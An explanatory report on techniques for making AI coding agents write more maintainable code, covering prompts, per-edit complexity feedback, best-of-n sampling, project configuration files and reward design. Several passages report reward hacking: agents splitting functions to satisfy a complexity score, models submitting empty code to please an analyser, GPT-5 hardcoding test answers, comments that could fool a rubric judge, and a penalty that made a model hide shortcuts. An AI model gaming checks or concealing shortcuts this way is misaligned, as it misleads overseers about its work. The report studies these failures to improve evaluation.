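Developers can change an agent's instructions, the feedback it gets while it works, or the number of attempts it makes without retraining the model. If the code improves, the model could already write better code but didn't do so by default. By this standard, much of the complexity and repetition in agents' code is default behaviour. In SlopCodeBench, a page of instructions cut erosion by a third to a half, and feedback after every edit brought it close to zero. But neither made programs pass noticeably more tests, and agents can achieve some of the improvement by splitting functions without simplifying them.

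### Instructions at the start of each checkpoint

In the main SlopCodeBench experiments, the prompt asked only for a complete solution. Orlanski and colleagues also ran three models with two prompts about quality:

- The anti-slop prompt asks the agent to group functions into files by purpose and forbids oversized functions and classes. It also lists habits to avoid, such as unusual defensive checks, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, trivial wrappers and variables used only once.
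- The plan-first prompt asks the agent to make a plan, write a simple solution, check that it is correct and then refactor it. It has the same list of habits, but it doesn't forbid oversized functions.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Fully correct checkpoints | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
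| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models. The anti-slop prompt did more, cutting erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%. With it, GPT-5.5's programs had less erosion than the average human project (0.21 compared with 0.34) and almost the same verbosity (0.21 compared with 0.19). The comparison with human projects is rough, but the model could clearly do better than its high scores under the basic prompt.

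The prompts had much less effect on how fast the code got worse. The quality scores still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it started with. Starting with less erosion still helps, because a program that then worsens at the same pace stays less eroded. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, GPT-5.5's programs would need more than 20 extra checkpoints to lose the advantage the anti-slop prompt gave them, and the longest problem has eight checkpoints.

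The code may have kept getting worse partly because of the wording of the anti-slop prompt. From the second checkpoint on, the prompt includes an instruction to focus only on adding the new features, which could discourage the agent from reorganising older code. This can't be the whole explanation, because code written with the plan-first prompt also got worse, and that prompt has no such line and includes an instruction to refactor at every checkpoint.

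The effect on correctness is less clear. The share of fully correct checkpoints fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. Most of the loss came from GPT-5.5, which fell from 29 fully correct checkpoints to 18 and 16 respectively. But one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail, and the paper lists only one run for each combination of model and prompt. When tests from earlier checkpoints are excluded, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 28.1% to 24.0% with either prompt, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly with both. The plan-first prompt also slightly raised the share of checkpoints where the program met every explicit requirement in the specification. The prompts may therefore make some mistakes more likely, but this experiment is too small to show how many.

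The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%. That could be worth paying for a program that somebody will maintain for years, but not for a script that runs once.

### Feedback after every edit

An agent reads its prompt before it has written any code, so the prompt can't point to a particular function that has grown too big. Chapados and colleagues tested whether agents write simpler code when they get this information as they work. Their method, Metrics-in-the-Loop, repeats four steps:

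1. The agent works as usual until it changes a file.
2. A measuring tool calculates the cyclomatic complexity of each function the agent has just changed.
3. Before the model's next call, the harness adds a short message that lists the changed functions with a complexity above 6, starting with the most complex.
4. The agent can rework those functions or carry on with the task. Its next change to the code triggers a new message.

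For one function in the Python library attrs, the main part of the message looked roughly like this:

```text
Changed functions over the limit:
  attrib   (src/attr/_make.py, line 60)   complexity 18, limit 6
```

The general advice after the list is to simplify nested logic, move separate responsibilities into clearly named helpers, merge repeated branches and avoid pointless one-line wrappers. It puts correct results ahead of refactoring.

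A message like this could improve the code just by mentioning quality so often, even if the agent ignored the numbers. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared five versions of the experiment, known as arms:

| Arm | Message after each change to the code |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Reminder | The general advice, without measurements |
| Complexity | The advice and a list of functions with a complexity above 6 |
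| Coverage | The advice and a list of functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests never run |
| Combined | The advice and both lists |

They ran all five arms with four models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM-5.3. The tasks came from SlopCodeBench, SWE-EVO and Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications.

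The effect on erosion was largest in SlopCodeBench. In this table, the first and last columns of figures are approximate because they combine an average with a reported difference:

| Model | No message | Reminder | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.63 | 0.43 | below 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.53 | below 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.70 | below 0.01 |

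The reminder alone lowered erosion for every model, and for Haiku it produced nearly all of the reduction. Haiku must therefore already have been able to recognise and fix overly complex functions. The other three models needed the list of complexity measurements to bring erosion close to zero. With the list, they brought at least 94% of the listed functions within the limit by the end. With the reminder alone, they fixed only about 5% of the functions that exceeded the limit.

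The feedback also prevented the steady rise in erosion that prompts had mostly failed to stop. With the complexity list, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. One likely reason is that the agent gets a new message after each change, whereas a prompt at the start of a checkpoint may have less influence after hundreds of tool calls. But the experiment had no arm that stated the limit of 6 without measuring the code, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the measurements rather than from having a clear target.

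Erosion fell less on the other benchmarks. Compared with the reminder, the complexity list cut erosion on Commit0 by about half for three of the models and by 86% for GPT-6 Luna. On SWE-EVO, it lowered erosion by a few thousandths, and the result was statistically clear for only two models. The original developers wrote most of the code in SWE-EVO, so an agent's changes have little effect on the whole project's score.

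Simpler functions didn't lead to a detectable gain in correctness. With the complexity list, the share of hidden tests that programs passed rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points in SlopCodeBench and 1.0 in Commit0, and both differences could easily be chance. In the combined arm, it rose by 3.1 points in Commit0 and fell by 1.7 in SlopCodeBench. Neither change was clearly different from zero, though a second analysis suggested a small loss in SlopCodeBench. Agents had the same token budget in every arm, so the extra work on tests and structure may have left fewer tokens for the task itself.

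Complexity feedback adds few tokens to a run, typically about 1% of the total or less in the runs where this was measured. Coverage feedback adds more time because the tool has to run the agent's tests after each change. In SlopCodeBench, these test runs added a third or more to the time the model itself took. Coverage feedback alone also didn't lower erosion, and it raised erosion slightly for three of the models.

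### Splitting functions without simplifying them

An agent can satisfy a complexity limit by cutting a function in two. In the earlier search-tool example, `find_matches` had a complexity of 14 and the program's erosion was 0.71. An agent could make this change:

```python
# constructed example

# before: 13 decisions, complexity 14
def find_matches(text, rule):
    ...

# after: 6 decisions, complexity 7
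def find_matches(text, rule):
    ...
    return finish_matching(text, rule, found, position, flags)

# 7 decisions, complexity 8
def finish_matching(text, rule, found, position, flags):
    ...
```

No function now has a complexity above 10, so erosion drops to zero. The program still makes 13 decisions. (The two complexities add up to 15 because each function's count starts at one.) A maintainer must now also track five values that pass from one function to the other.

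A more useful split could have the same scores, so the erosion score can't distinguish between the two splits. For example, if one function searched text and the other searched the structure of the code, a developer could fix a fault in the structural search without reading the text search.

The limit of 6 doesn't prevent arbitrary splitting. Both halves in the example exceed it, so the agent would get another message, but it could respond by spreading the 13 decisions over three functions instead of two.

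To find out how much of the improvement came from splitting, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function with only one caller were written directly inside that caller. They did this for the reminder arm as well, so that both sides of the comparison got the same treatment. They also counted the branches in the whole program, because splitting a function doesn't remove any. In SlopCodeBench, the complexity list had these effects compared with the reminder:

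| Model | Fall in erosion | Fall after undoing the splits | Change in total branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.42 | 0.04 | −16% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.53 | 0.08 | −16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.69 | 0.06 | −14% |

For every model except Haiku, about nine-tenths of the drop in the erosion score disappeared, so most of the drop depended on dividing code into more functions. Branch counts suggest agents also simplified some of the logic, but by much less than the drop implies. In Commit0, the total branch count barely changed for DeepSeek and GLM, but fell by 16% for Luna.

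The check is deliberately harsh and undoes good splits along with bad ones. Chapados and colleagues read the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs and judged that 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a developer could test separately. Verbosity, which the messages never mentioned, also improved in SlopCodeBench for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. The feedback therefore seems to have made the code somewhat better organised, but far less than one would expect from an erosion score close to zero.

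### Choosing the best of several attempts

Developers can also improve code by having a model solve the same task several times and keeping the best result. This is called best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of attempts. Suppose four attempts have 12, 18, 22 and 28 style faults per thousand lines. The average is 20, but a developer who picks the best attempt gets 12, even though the model hasn't improved.

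This affects how other techniques should be judged. If a method calls the model four times and produces code with 15 faults, it may look better than a typical single attempt, but the developer could have got 12 faults by sampling four times and choosing among the results. Kadam found that few of the 628 studies in his review gave the simpler method the same number of calls. He selected the studies from 6,942 records published between July 2021 and October 2026, using a language model to help screen them.

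He then ran his own comparison on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. Seven of the techniques don't involve training:

- quality instructions: the prompt names the quality to improve;
- planning: the model outlines the program's structure before writing it;
- self-critique: the model criticises its own code and revises it;
- a reviewer: the model also plays a separate reviewer, which comments on the code;
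- retrieval: the prompt includes passages from style guides and examples of secure code;
- an analyser loop: the model gets up to three faults at a time from static analysers, and a revision replaces the old code only if it has fewer faults and passes the example tests;
- best-of-n: the system discards attempts that fail the example tests and ranks the others by their static analyser faults.

With four calls per task, Claude Opus 5.5 got these results. The judge's score runs from 1 to 5, and lower is better in the other two columns:

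| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| Quality instructions | 20.0 | 7.53 | 4.42 |
| Planning | 18.7 | 7.32 | 4.59 |
| Self-critique | 20.5 | 7.54 | 4.31 |
| Reviewer | 17.8 | 7.01 | 4.47 |
| Retrieval | 17.3 | 7.66 | 4.52 |
| Analyser loop | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 |
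| Best of four | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 |

The first column favors best-of-n, which ranks attempts by faults closely related to the ones counted there. Kadam therefore also compared the techniques on four measures that the ranking didn't use: cognitive complexity, the judge's score and two tests of whether working code is secure. Across four models, best-of-n matched or beat each of the other six techniques in 13 to 16 of the 16 comparisons.

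The analyser loop had by far the fewest issues, but the judge preferred best-of-n on all four models. As with complexity feedback, the agent got much better on what the tool counted, but mostly not on other measures. The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, so it may have favoured its own code in the table. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the analyser loop clearly below best-of-n on three of the four models. Human raters saw little difference between the techniques, and their average rating for each was within 0.19 points of best-of-n on a five-point scale.

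In a broader test on one of the Gemma models, Kadam compared best-of-n with 66 published techniques, some of which involved training. Of these, 51 had a higher average score than a single attempt on the quality they targeted. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, and 22 were clearly worse. With so many comparisons, chance would likely produce about two clear wins.

### Why the prompt results differ

Kadam's results for quality instructions seem to contradict SlopCodeBench. With a single call, the instructions added 4 to 7 maintainability issues per thousand lines on every model and made the code 9% to 14% longer. In SlopCodeBench, similar instructions made code less complex and less repetitive.

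There are several possible reasons. In Kadam's tests of maintainability, even the basic prompt included a requirement such as clear naming or a certain number of modules, so the extra instructions had less to add. The tasks were mostly single functions or small edits, where duplicated code or a 200-line function is unlikely. The two studies also used different measures. An analyser may report a missing comment or a poor name as an issue, but neither affects erosion. Finally, an agent in SlopCodeBench could reread and revise its code, whereas a model with one call could not.

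The SlopCodeBench result is probably the better guide for a non-standard task, where an agent builds a whole program and chooses its structure. But it covers only three models from one company.

It is also uncertain whether best-of-n would work as well for a coding agent. Each attempt is a complete run, so four attempts cost about four times as much as one. Kadam tried this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in existing projects, but reported only whether the code worked. Choosing from four runs lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 75.2% to 71.9% and raised GPT-6.1 Sol's from 76.6% to 79.9%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

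Ranking also can't produce a design that none of the attempts contains. If an agent makes four attempts at the charity's program and mixes the matching rules with the letter-writing code in all of them, the top-ranked one may just have tidier names. More attempts can also do harm, because the top-ranked code may be tidy but have a bug that the example tests miss. With both Gemma models, drawing more samples kept lowering the number of maintainability issues but also made the chosen code fail more hidden tests on one older benchmark.

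### Instructions kept with the project

Regular users of coding agents often save instructions in the project instead of repeating them in every prompt. Files such as `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `.cursorrules` can contain a description of the project's design, coding rules or a list of checks for the agent to run. Many harnesses load these files automatically.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, compared open-source projects with and without files of this kind. Their main analysis covers about 400 projects in which a coding agent was the first AI tool. Like the study of Cursor described earlier, it uses difference-in-differences to estimate the effects of adoption:

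| Change after adopting agents | Projects with configuration files | Projects without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +26.7% | +52.7% |
| Static analyser warnings | +14.0% | +24.1% |
| Duplicated lines as a share of the code | +14.2% | +15.4% |
| Commits per month | +27.5% | +37.6% |
| Lines added per month | +68.7% | +48.1% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with configuration files as in those without, even though the projects with the files had the larger increase in new code. Duplication rose almost equally in both groups.

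This is only weak evidence that the files themselves helped. Fewer than 4% of the configured projects in the main analysis had such a file before the month they adopted an agent. The others added one that month or later, some perhaps because they had already noticed problems. The teams that wrote these files may also have reviewed code more carefully or used better models. Across the wider sample, configured projects were more popular, with a median of 174 GitHub stars compared with 55.

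The difference in complexity could also be partly chance. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the gap between them is about 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about 2. The study also recorded only whether a file existed, so a project could count as configured because of a file that explained how to run the tests and contained nothing about design.

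Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their findings as a hypothesis for others to test. A direct test would be to give agents the same series of tasks with a detailed file, a vague file or no file. A useful file is often only a few pages long, so it may be worth writing one before anyone runs that test.

### Asking for a simpler version

Karpathy had less success with written instructions. In January 2026, he wrote on X that agents' bad habits, such as leaving dead code behind, had persisted despite a few simple instructions in `CLAUDE.md` (quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by bigwheels, 2026). He found that having the agent plan first helped somewhat.

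A specific question worked much better. Karpathy described agents writing a bloated, fragile solution of 1,000 lines. When he asked whether they could do it a simpler way, they agreed and immediately cut it to 100 lines. His account is informal, and he didn't report whether the short versions handled every case the long ones did. If they did, the agents were already able to write the simpler program before he asked.

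However, Karpathy had thought of a simpler design himself and included it in his question. The charity's treasurer probably couldn't do the same, and might not realise that 1,000 lines was too many. The treasurer could still ask the agent to look for a simpler version after each change, much like the reminder in Metrics-in-the-Loop. That reminder brought Haiku's erosion close to zero, but GPT-6 Luna's programs still had most of their complexity in a few large functions.

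## Training models to write maintainable code

Prompts, feedback and sampling leave the model unchanged, so developers have to apply them again on every task. Training could make better code the default. Developers can add an analyser's verdict to the test reward, learn a reward from examples of better and worse code, choose what the model imitates, or reward code based on how well later changes to it go. The first three methods clearly reduce the faults that the training signal measures. There is little evidence that they improve the design of a whole program, partly because most experiments use short, self-contained tasks. Kadam's review includes 124 studies of training techniques. Most target speed or security, and only 15 measure a quality they don't target.

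### Adding an analyser to the test reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined unit tests with a static analyser in a method called REAL. The reward for each program is:

```text
quality  = 1 if the analyser finds no faults, otherwise 0
function = share of unit tests passed
reward   = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

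A program that doesn't run gets −1.
```

The weight α sets how much quality counts. The paper's overview describes a plain average, which means an α of 0.5.

The analyser for maintainability is MyPy, which checks type annotations in Python. Type annotations are notes in the code that specify, for example, that a function takes text and returns a number. In one program, a function for converting temperatures declares the temperature as text but then does arithmetic on it. MyPy reports the contradiction and the missing annotation for the result.

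The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,038 programming problems and tested them on 519 others. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got these results:

| Method | Passes all tests | No MyPy faults | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Prompt asking for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Imitating clean solutions | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
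| Reward for tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Reward for MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reward for both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

REAL raised the share of programs that met both standards from about 10% to 60%. The model trained with REAL passed as many tests as one trained on tests alone, so the cleaner annotations did not reduce correctness. The prompt barely helped, which suggests that the problem wasn't just a lack of instructions.

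The tests-only row gives some before-and-after evidence, which arguments about reinforcement learning usually lack. Training on tests alone left the 7-billion-parameter model's annotations about as poor as before. The share of clean programs rose slightly for the middle model, from 14.1% to 14.6%, and fell for the smallest, from 21.8% to 17.3%. Rewarding only test results therefore did little to improve this aspect of the code.

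The effect on security was much worse. Yao and colleagues ran the same comparison on tasks that query a database, where a program can insert a user's text in two ways:

```python
# constructed example

# unsafe: the user's text becomes part of the command
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM donors WHERE city = '" + city + "'")

# safe: the database treats the text only as a value
cur.execute("SELECT name FROM donors WHERE city = ?", (city,))
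```

Both versions work when the city is Leeds, but an attacker can type text that changes what the unsafe command does. After training on tests alone, the share of programs that passed the analyser's safety check fell from 88.2% to 5.9% for the largest model, and to below 10% for the other two. With REAL, all of the largest model's programs passed the check, and its test score was only about a point lower than with the tests-only reward. The test set had just 85 tasks, and the analyser was designed to flag too much rather than too little. Even so, this is strong evidence that training on tests can worsen qualities the tests don't cover.

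Rewarding quality alone caused a different problem, because models could score well with code that didn't work. In early security experiments, the model learned to submit empty code or comments, in which the analyser could find no faults. Using MyPy as the only reward had a similar effect on the smallest model. It wrote clean programs 99.8% of the time but passed all the tests on only 4.4% of problems, down from 19.7%. The largest model's pass rate fell by only a few points.

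MyPy also checks only a small part of what makes code maintainable. The 240-line `main()` function that Opus 4.7 wrote for forge could pass MyPy with the right type annotations. The reference solutions in this experiment averaged 152 tokens, roughly one or two dozen lines of code, so the model had few structural decisions to make. Since MyPy supplied both the reward and the final quality score, the results don't show whether a maintainer would prefer the code.

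### Additive and gated rewards

REAL's reward is additive, so a program can make up for failed tests by having no faults. A gated reward counts quality only if the program passes its tests. One version gives 0 to any program that fails a test, 0.5 to a program that passes them all, and another 0.5 if the analyser also finds nothing. A stricter rule pays only when a program meets both standards. Here is how the three rules treat the same solutions:

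| Solution (constructed example) | Tests passed | Faults | Additive, α = 0.5 | Gated | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, but lacks one annotation | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tidy, but mostly broken | 4 of 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| A stub that always returns `None` | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The additive rule ranks the mostly broken program first and gives the stub the same score as the working program. The gated rule ranks the working program first. The strict rule gives all three the same score, so a model that produced only these three attempts would learn nothing from the task.

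A correct and clean program gets a reward of 1 under all three rules, which helps explain why REAL worked despite its additive reward. The choice of rule matters most when a model rarely meets both standards. On one of the security datasets, the smallest model passed all the tests on 58.5% of tasks when trained with REAL and 73.2% when trained with the tests-only reward, so adding the quality term made it less likely to write working code.

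Gates also differ in what a program must do to pass. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), the analyser Pylint scores any program that Python can parse, which would include the stub. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which covers code that produces images, gives 0 to programs that don't run or don't display anything. Posterior-GRPO, which Masud and colleagues describe, rewards the quality of a model's reasoning only after the resulting code has run correctly.

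A gate based on tests still lets through any hack that passes them. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect programs that recognise the test cases and return the expected answers. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the benchmark's tasks. A gated reward would give such a program the maximum score if it also had neat annotations.

### Reward models trained on code changes

An analyser can only find faults that someone has written a rule for. A reward model instead learns to score code from pairs of examples, one better than the other. The usual training method converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

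```text
probability that A is better = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))
```

If version A scores 2 and version B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being better. If A really is better, training widens the gap between the scores.

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) assembled more than 350,000 such pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. Many come from GitHub. When a developer tidied up a file and the project kept the change, the new version counts as better than the old one. *Themis* looked for changes with a single clear purpose, so that a bug fix wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement in style. Most of the training examples also specify which quality the reward model should judge.

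They then tested their models and dozens of others on about 8,900 separate pairs. The table shows how often four of the models chose the better version, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Reward model | Readability and maintainability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B to 8B: the 8B model | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 75.5% | 87.7% |
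| AceCodeRM-32B | 46.4% | 73.7% |

AceCodeRM specialises in code, but it did no better than guessing on maintainability. The Themis models show that a fairly small model can learn to recognise the kind of tidying that developers do. The model trained on all five qualities was also more accurate on each one than a model trained on that quality alone.

Themis may lead partly because the researchers collected many of the training and test pairs in the same way, though from different projects and years. Each GitHub pair also involves a change to only one file, so a model can learn from them that a clearer name or a shorter function is better, but not whether the charity's matching rules should be in a separate file from its letters. And the pairs record what a developer considered an improvement at the time, but not whether it made later changes easier.

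A model in training could also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Even the largest Themis model scores the worse version of the code higher in about 12% of the pairs that test maintainability.

### Rubrics graded by a model

Instead of one overall score, a model can grade code against a list of criteria. Several projects from 2026 use such rubrics in training:

- *PrismaCoder* has a judge model grade the code and the image it produces against a rubric for that task, then compares each attempt with others at the same task, as GRPO does.
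- *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has an agent write a weighted rubric for each bug report. The criteria can cover which functions to change, what must stay the same, whether the agent repeats useless checks and how many steps it takes.
- *CODESKILL* (2026) trains a model to write reusable advice for coding agents and grades the advice with yes-or-no questions. The reward is the share of questions answered yes.

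These rubrics could include maintainability, but they mostly cover other things. A limit on steps, as in *SWE-TRACE*, might even discourage an agent from reorganising code, because that takes extra steps.

The wording and number of criteria also affect what a model learns. In *CODESKILL*, a topic's weight depends on how many questions it has. If a code rubric used the same rule, with eight questions about names and comments and two about design, a program could fail both design questions and still score 0.8. FrontierCode's blockers would prevent this, because failing one brings the score to zero.

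*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) includes rules for writing rubrics that compare unfinished runs of a coding agent. Each criterion must distinguish between the attempts, and a rubric can use words such as "thoroughness" or "best practice" only if it defines the evidence for them. This should make grading more consistent. But the rules allow a rubric to consider some details of the code only if those details create a concrete risk that affects the outcome of the task, so a design that works today but causes problems the next time the code changes might not qualify.

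### Length bias and gaming

Model judges can favour longer answers, as reward models often do. Kadam found no study of code that controlled for this bias when using a readability judge as a reward. Without that control, training can produce bloated code, as it did with the Qwen team's web pages.

Counting faults doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on whether the score takes length into account:

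```text
constructed example

original program        12 faults in 400 lines = 30 per 1,000 lines
with 200 needless,
but clean, lines        12 faults in 600 lines = 20 per 1,000 lines
empty program            0 faults
```

Rewarding a model for fewer faults per thousand lines encourages padding, while rewarding it for fewer faults in total encourages leaving things out. Kadam therefore reports both figures. In one case he mentions, nearly empty output got a perfect maintainability index and no warnings.

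Judges vary widely in how well they agree with people. In one study that Kadam cites, a model's readability scores for Python correlated at only 0.02 with human ratings. In his own experiments, Claude Opus 5.5's scores correlated at 0.72 with the average of two people's ratings, while the two people's ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other. So a strong judge with clear instructions can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. But none of the models he tested had been trained against that judge, and its weaknesses would matter most in that kind of training.

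An agent could game a rubric with just a comment. For example, if the rubric gives credit for explaining a program's design, the agent could write a 200-line function and add a comment claiming the code is split into clean modules. A careful judge would notice the mismatch, but if it missed one even occasionally, training would make such comments more common.

Penalties can also hide bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that a misapplied penalty made a model discuss its shortcuts less openly, but not necessarily take fewer of them.

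### Choosing what the model imitates

Instead of designing a reward, developers can train the model on good code. They might select the best existing programs, rewrite poor ones, or keep only the model's own solutions that pass both the tests and an analyser's checks. In the REAL experiment, training the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate clean solutions removed most MyPy faults but lowered its test score from 59.0% to 52.6%.

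The early language model phi-1 is a well-known example of selecting training data. According to Kadam, GPT-4 rated about 100,000 files for their educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings filtered a much larger collection of code from the web. The resulting model was small but scored high on a test of correctness. Kadam notes that developers of larger models also filter their training data for properties like readability, but report only whether the resulting models' code works.

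SmellCC, a technique from 2026, uses a model to rewrite the programs in a training set without code smells. According to Kadam's summary, a model trained on the rewritten programs produced 61% fewer smells than one trained on the originals. This supports the idea that models learn some of their bad practices from human code. But SonarQube's count of smells could fall without the program being better divided into parts.

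Rewriting can introduce faults of its own. The researchers behind *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) had a model improve the security of programs over several rounds before using them as training data. One function finds out what type of file it has received:

```python
# simplified, with names and messages changed

# after one round
def file_type(name):
    try:
        return os.popen("file " + name).read()
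    except Exception as error:
        return str(error)

# after three rounds
def file_type(name):
    try:
        quoted = shlex.quote(name)
        done = subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/file", quoted],
                              check=True, text=True, capture_output=True)
        return done.stdout
    except subprocess.CalledProcessError as error:
        return "Could not find the file type: " + str(error)
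    except Exception as error:
        return str(error)
```

The first version passes the filename to a shell, which could run any command the filename contains. The later version removes this danger by not using a shell, but it still adds the quotation marks that a shell would need. As a result, it can't find a file called `my notes.txt`, because it looks for a name that includes those marks. The error handlers also return failures as ordinary text, which the rest of the program could treat as a description of the file.

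The paper calls this over-engineering and warns that such code may be less useful for training. Agents often write needless guards like these, and a model trained on thousands of functions like this one could learn to treat two error handlers as normal.

The same paper introduced Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe programs and focuses on the few tokens that determine whether the code is safe, such as the question mark placeholder in a safe database query. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that LPO reduced security problems by 19% to 40% and improved general code quality by 3% to 10%.

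This precision would be harder to achieve for maintainability. A missing annotation or a needless guard involves only a line or two, so a method like LPO could target it. But when an agent copies a 65-line function instead of adding a parameter to it, the good and bad versions differ across the whole copy and every call to it.

### Training compared with sampling

Kadam tested whether training achieves more than choosing the best of several attempts. He trained two Gemma 4 models in three ways: by imitating solutions that passed tests and had no analyser findings, by learning to prefer the passing solution with fewer findings, and by reinforcement learning with a reward that required both passing tests and no findings. Each trained model then made four attempts at every task, and Kadam picked the best using the same ranking rule as before. He compared the results with those of the untrained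 model under the same rule.

For Gemma 4 31B, the results were:

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no training | 26.5 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Best of four, no training | 19.2 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| Best of four after imitation | 16.7 | 8.46 | 4.54 |
| Best of four after preference training | 15.1 | 8.73 | 4.51 |
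| Best of four after reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.39 | 4.51 |

Reinforcement learning cut the number of issues by another third compared with sampling alone, but the other two columns barely changed. The analysers behind the training signal also contribute to the issue count, so an effect of training was most likely to appear in that column.

Kadam also compared the methods on the same four independent measures as before, which gave 24 comparisons across three training methods and two models. Training was clearly better in two, clearly worse in one, and not clearly different in the other 21. Human ratings differed from those for plain sampling by at most 0.07 points on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error.

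The effect on correctness depended on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, an older set of short problems, the trained versions of the 31B model scored 5.7 to 8.5 points lower than plain sampling, while the trained versions of the other Gemma model scored 2.3 to 6.5 points higher. There was no clear difference on problems from programming contests held after the models' training had ended. Kadam also tested the trained models as agents on long tasks in existing projects, where they solved about 10% to 15% of the tasks, similar to the untrained models.

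He separately tested ten published training techniques on Gemma 4 31B, mostly with one attempt per task. On every measure of their target, seven beat a single attempt from the untrained model, three beat choosing from two of its attempts, and none beat choosing from about four.

One of the ten was trained on GPT-3.5's ratings of other models' answers. In the original study, GPT-3.5's average score for one aspect of code quality rose from 6.16 to 7.89 after training. In Kadam's test, which used a different model and scored the code with Pylint, the score was 6.98 out of 10 with training and 6.83 without. The different model and the different scoring method may each explain some of the difference between the two gains.

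### Rewarding code for later changes

The most direct way to reward code that is easy to change is to test whether an agent can change it. After an agent completed one task, the same agent or another would try to make further changes to the code, and the first attempt would earn a higher reward if those changes succeeded. This avoids having to define good structure in advance.

It is hard to decide how much credit the first attempt deserves for a later result. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* explains that the later result depends on both the difficulty of the new task and the code the agent inherited, and that one sequence of tasks can't separate these effects. Its experiment separated them by also running the same task on the developers' code.

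GRPO could do something similar without the developers' code. Suppose eight first attempts all pass, and the training system gives each of them the same next change. The difficulty of that change affects all eight equally, so comparing each one with the group's average cancels it out. Four of the attempts have a clean design, which gives the next change an 85% chance of success, and four are hacks with a 50% chance, as in the earlier example:

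```text
average success   = (4 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.50) / 8 = 0.675

next change works:    advantage of about +0.69
next change fails:    advantage of about −1.44

average for a clean design = 0.85 × 0.69 − 0.15 × 1.44 = about +0.37
average for a hack         = 0.50 × 0.69 − 0.50 × 1.44 = about −0.37
```

On average, the clean designs score higher than the hacks, which they wouldn't if the reward covered only the first task. But half the hacks still receive a positive score, and about one in seven clean designs receives a strongly negative one.

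Real differences are likely to be smaller. In SWE-Maintain, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they built on their own code. Measuring a gap of that size with reasonable confidence takes roughly 600 pairs of independent runs. Training can average the noise over many tasks, so it wouldn't need that many for each program, but the signal is still weak and each run is expensive. Trying the next change four times for each of eight attempts would raise the number of runs from 8 to 40.

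The signal for tidiness alone may be even weaker. In the experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt, clean code saved tokens but didn't raise the agent's success rate, so a reward based on success would have given the agent almost no incentive to write it. Developers could reward low token use instead, but that signal is noisy too and might favour programs that do less.

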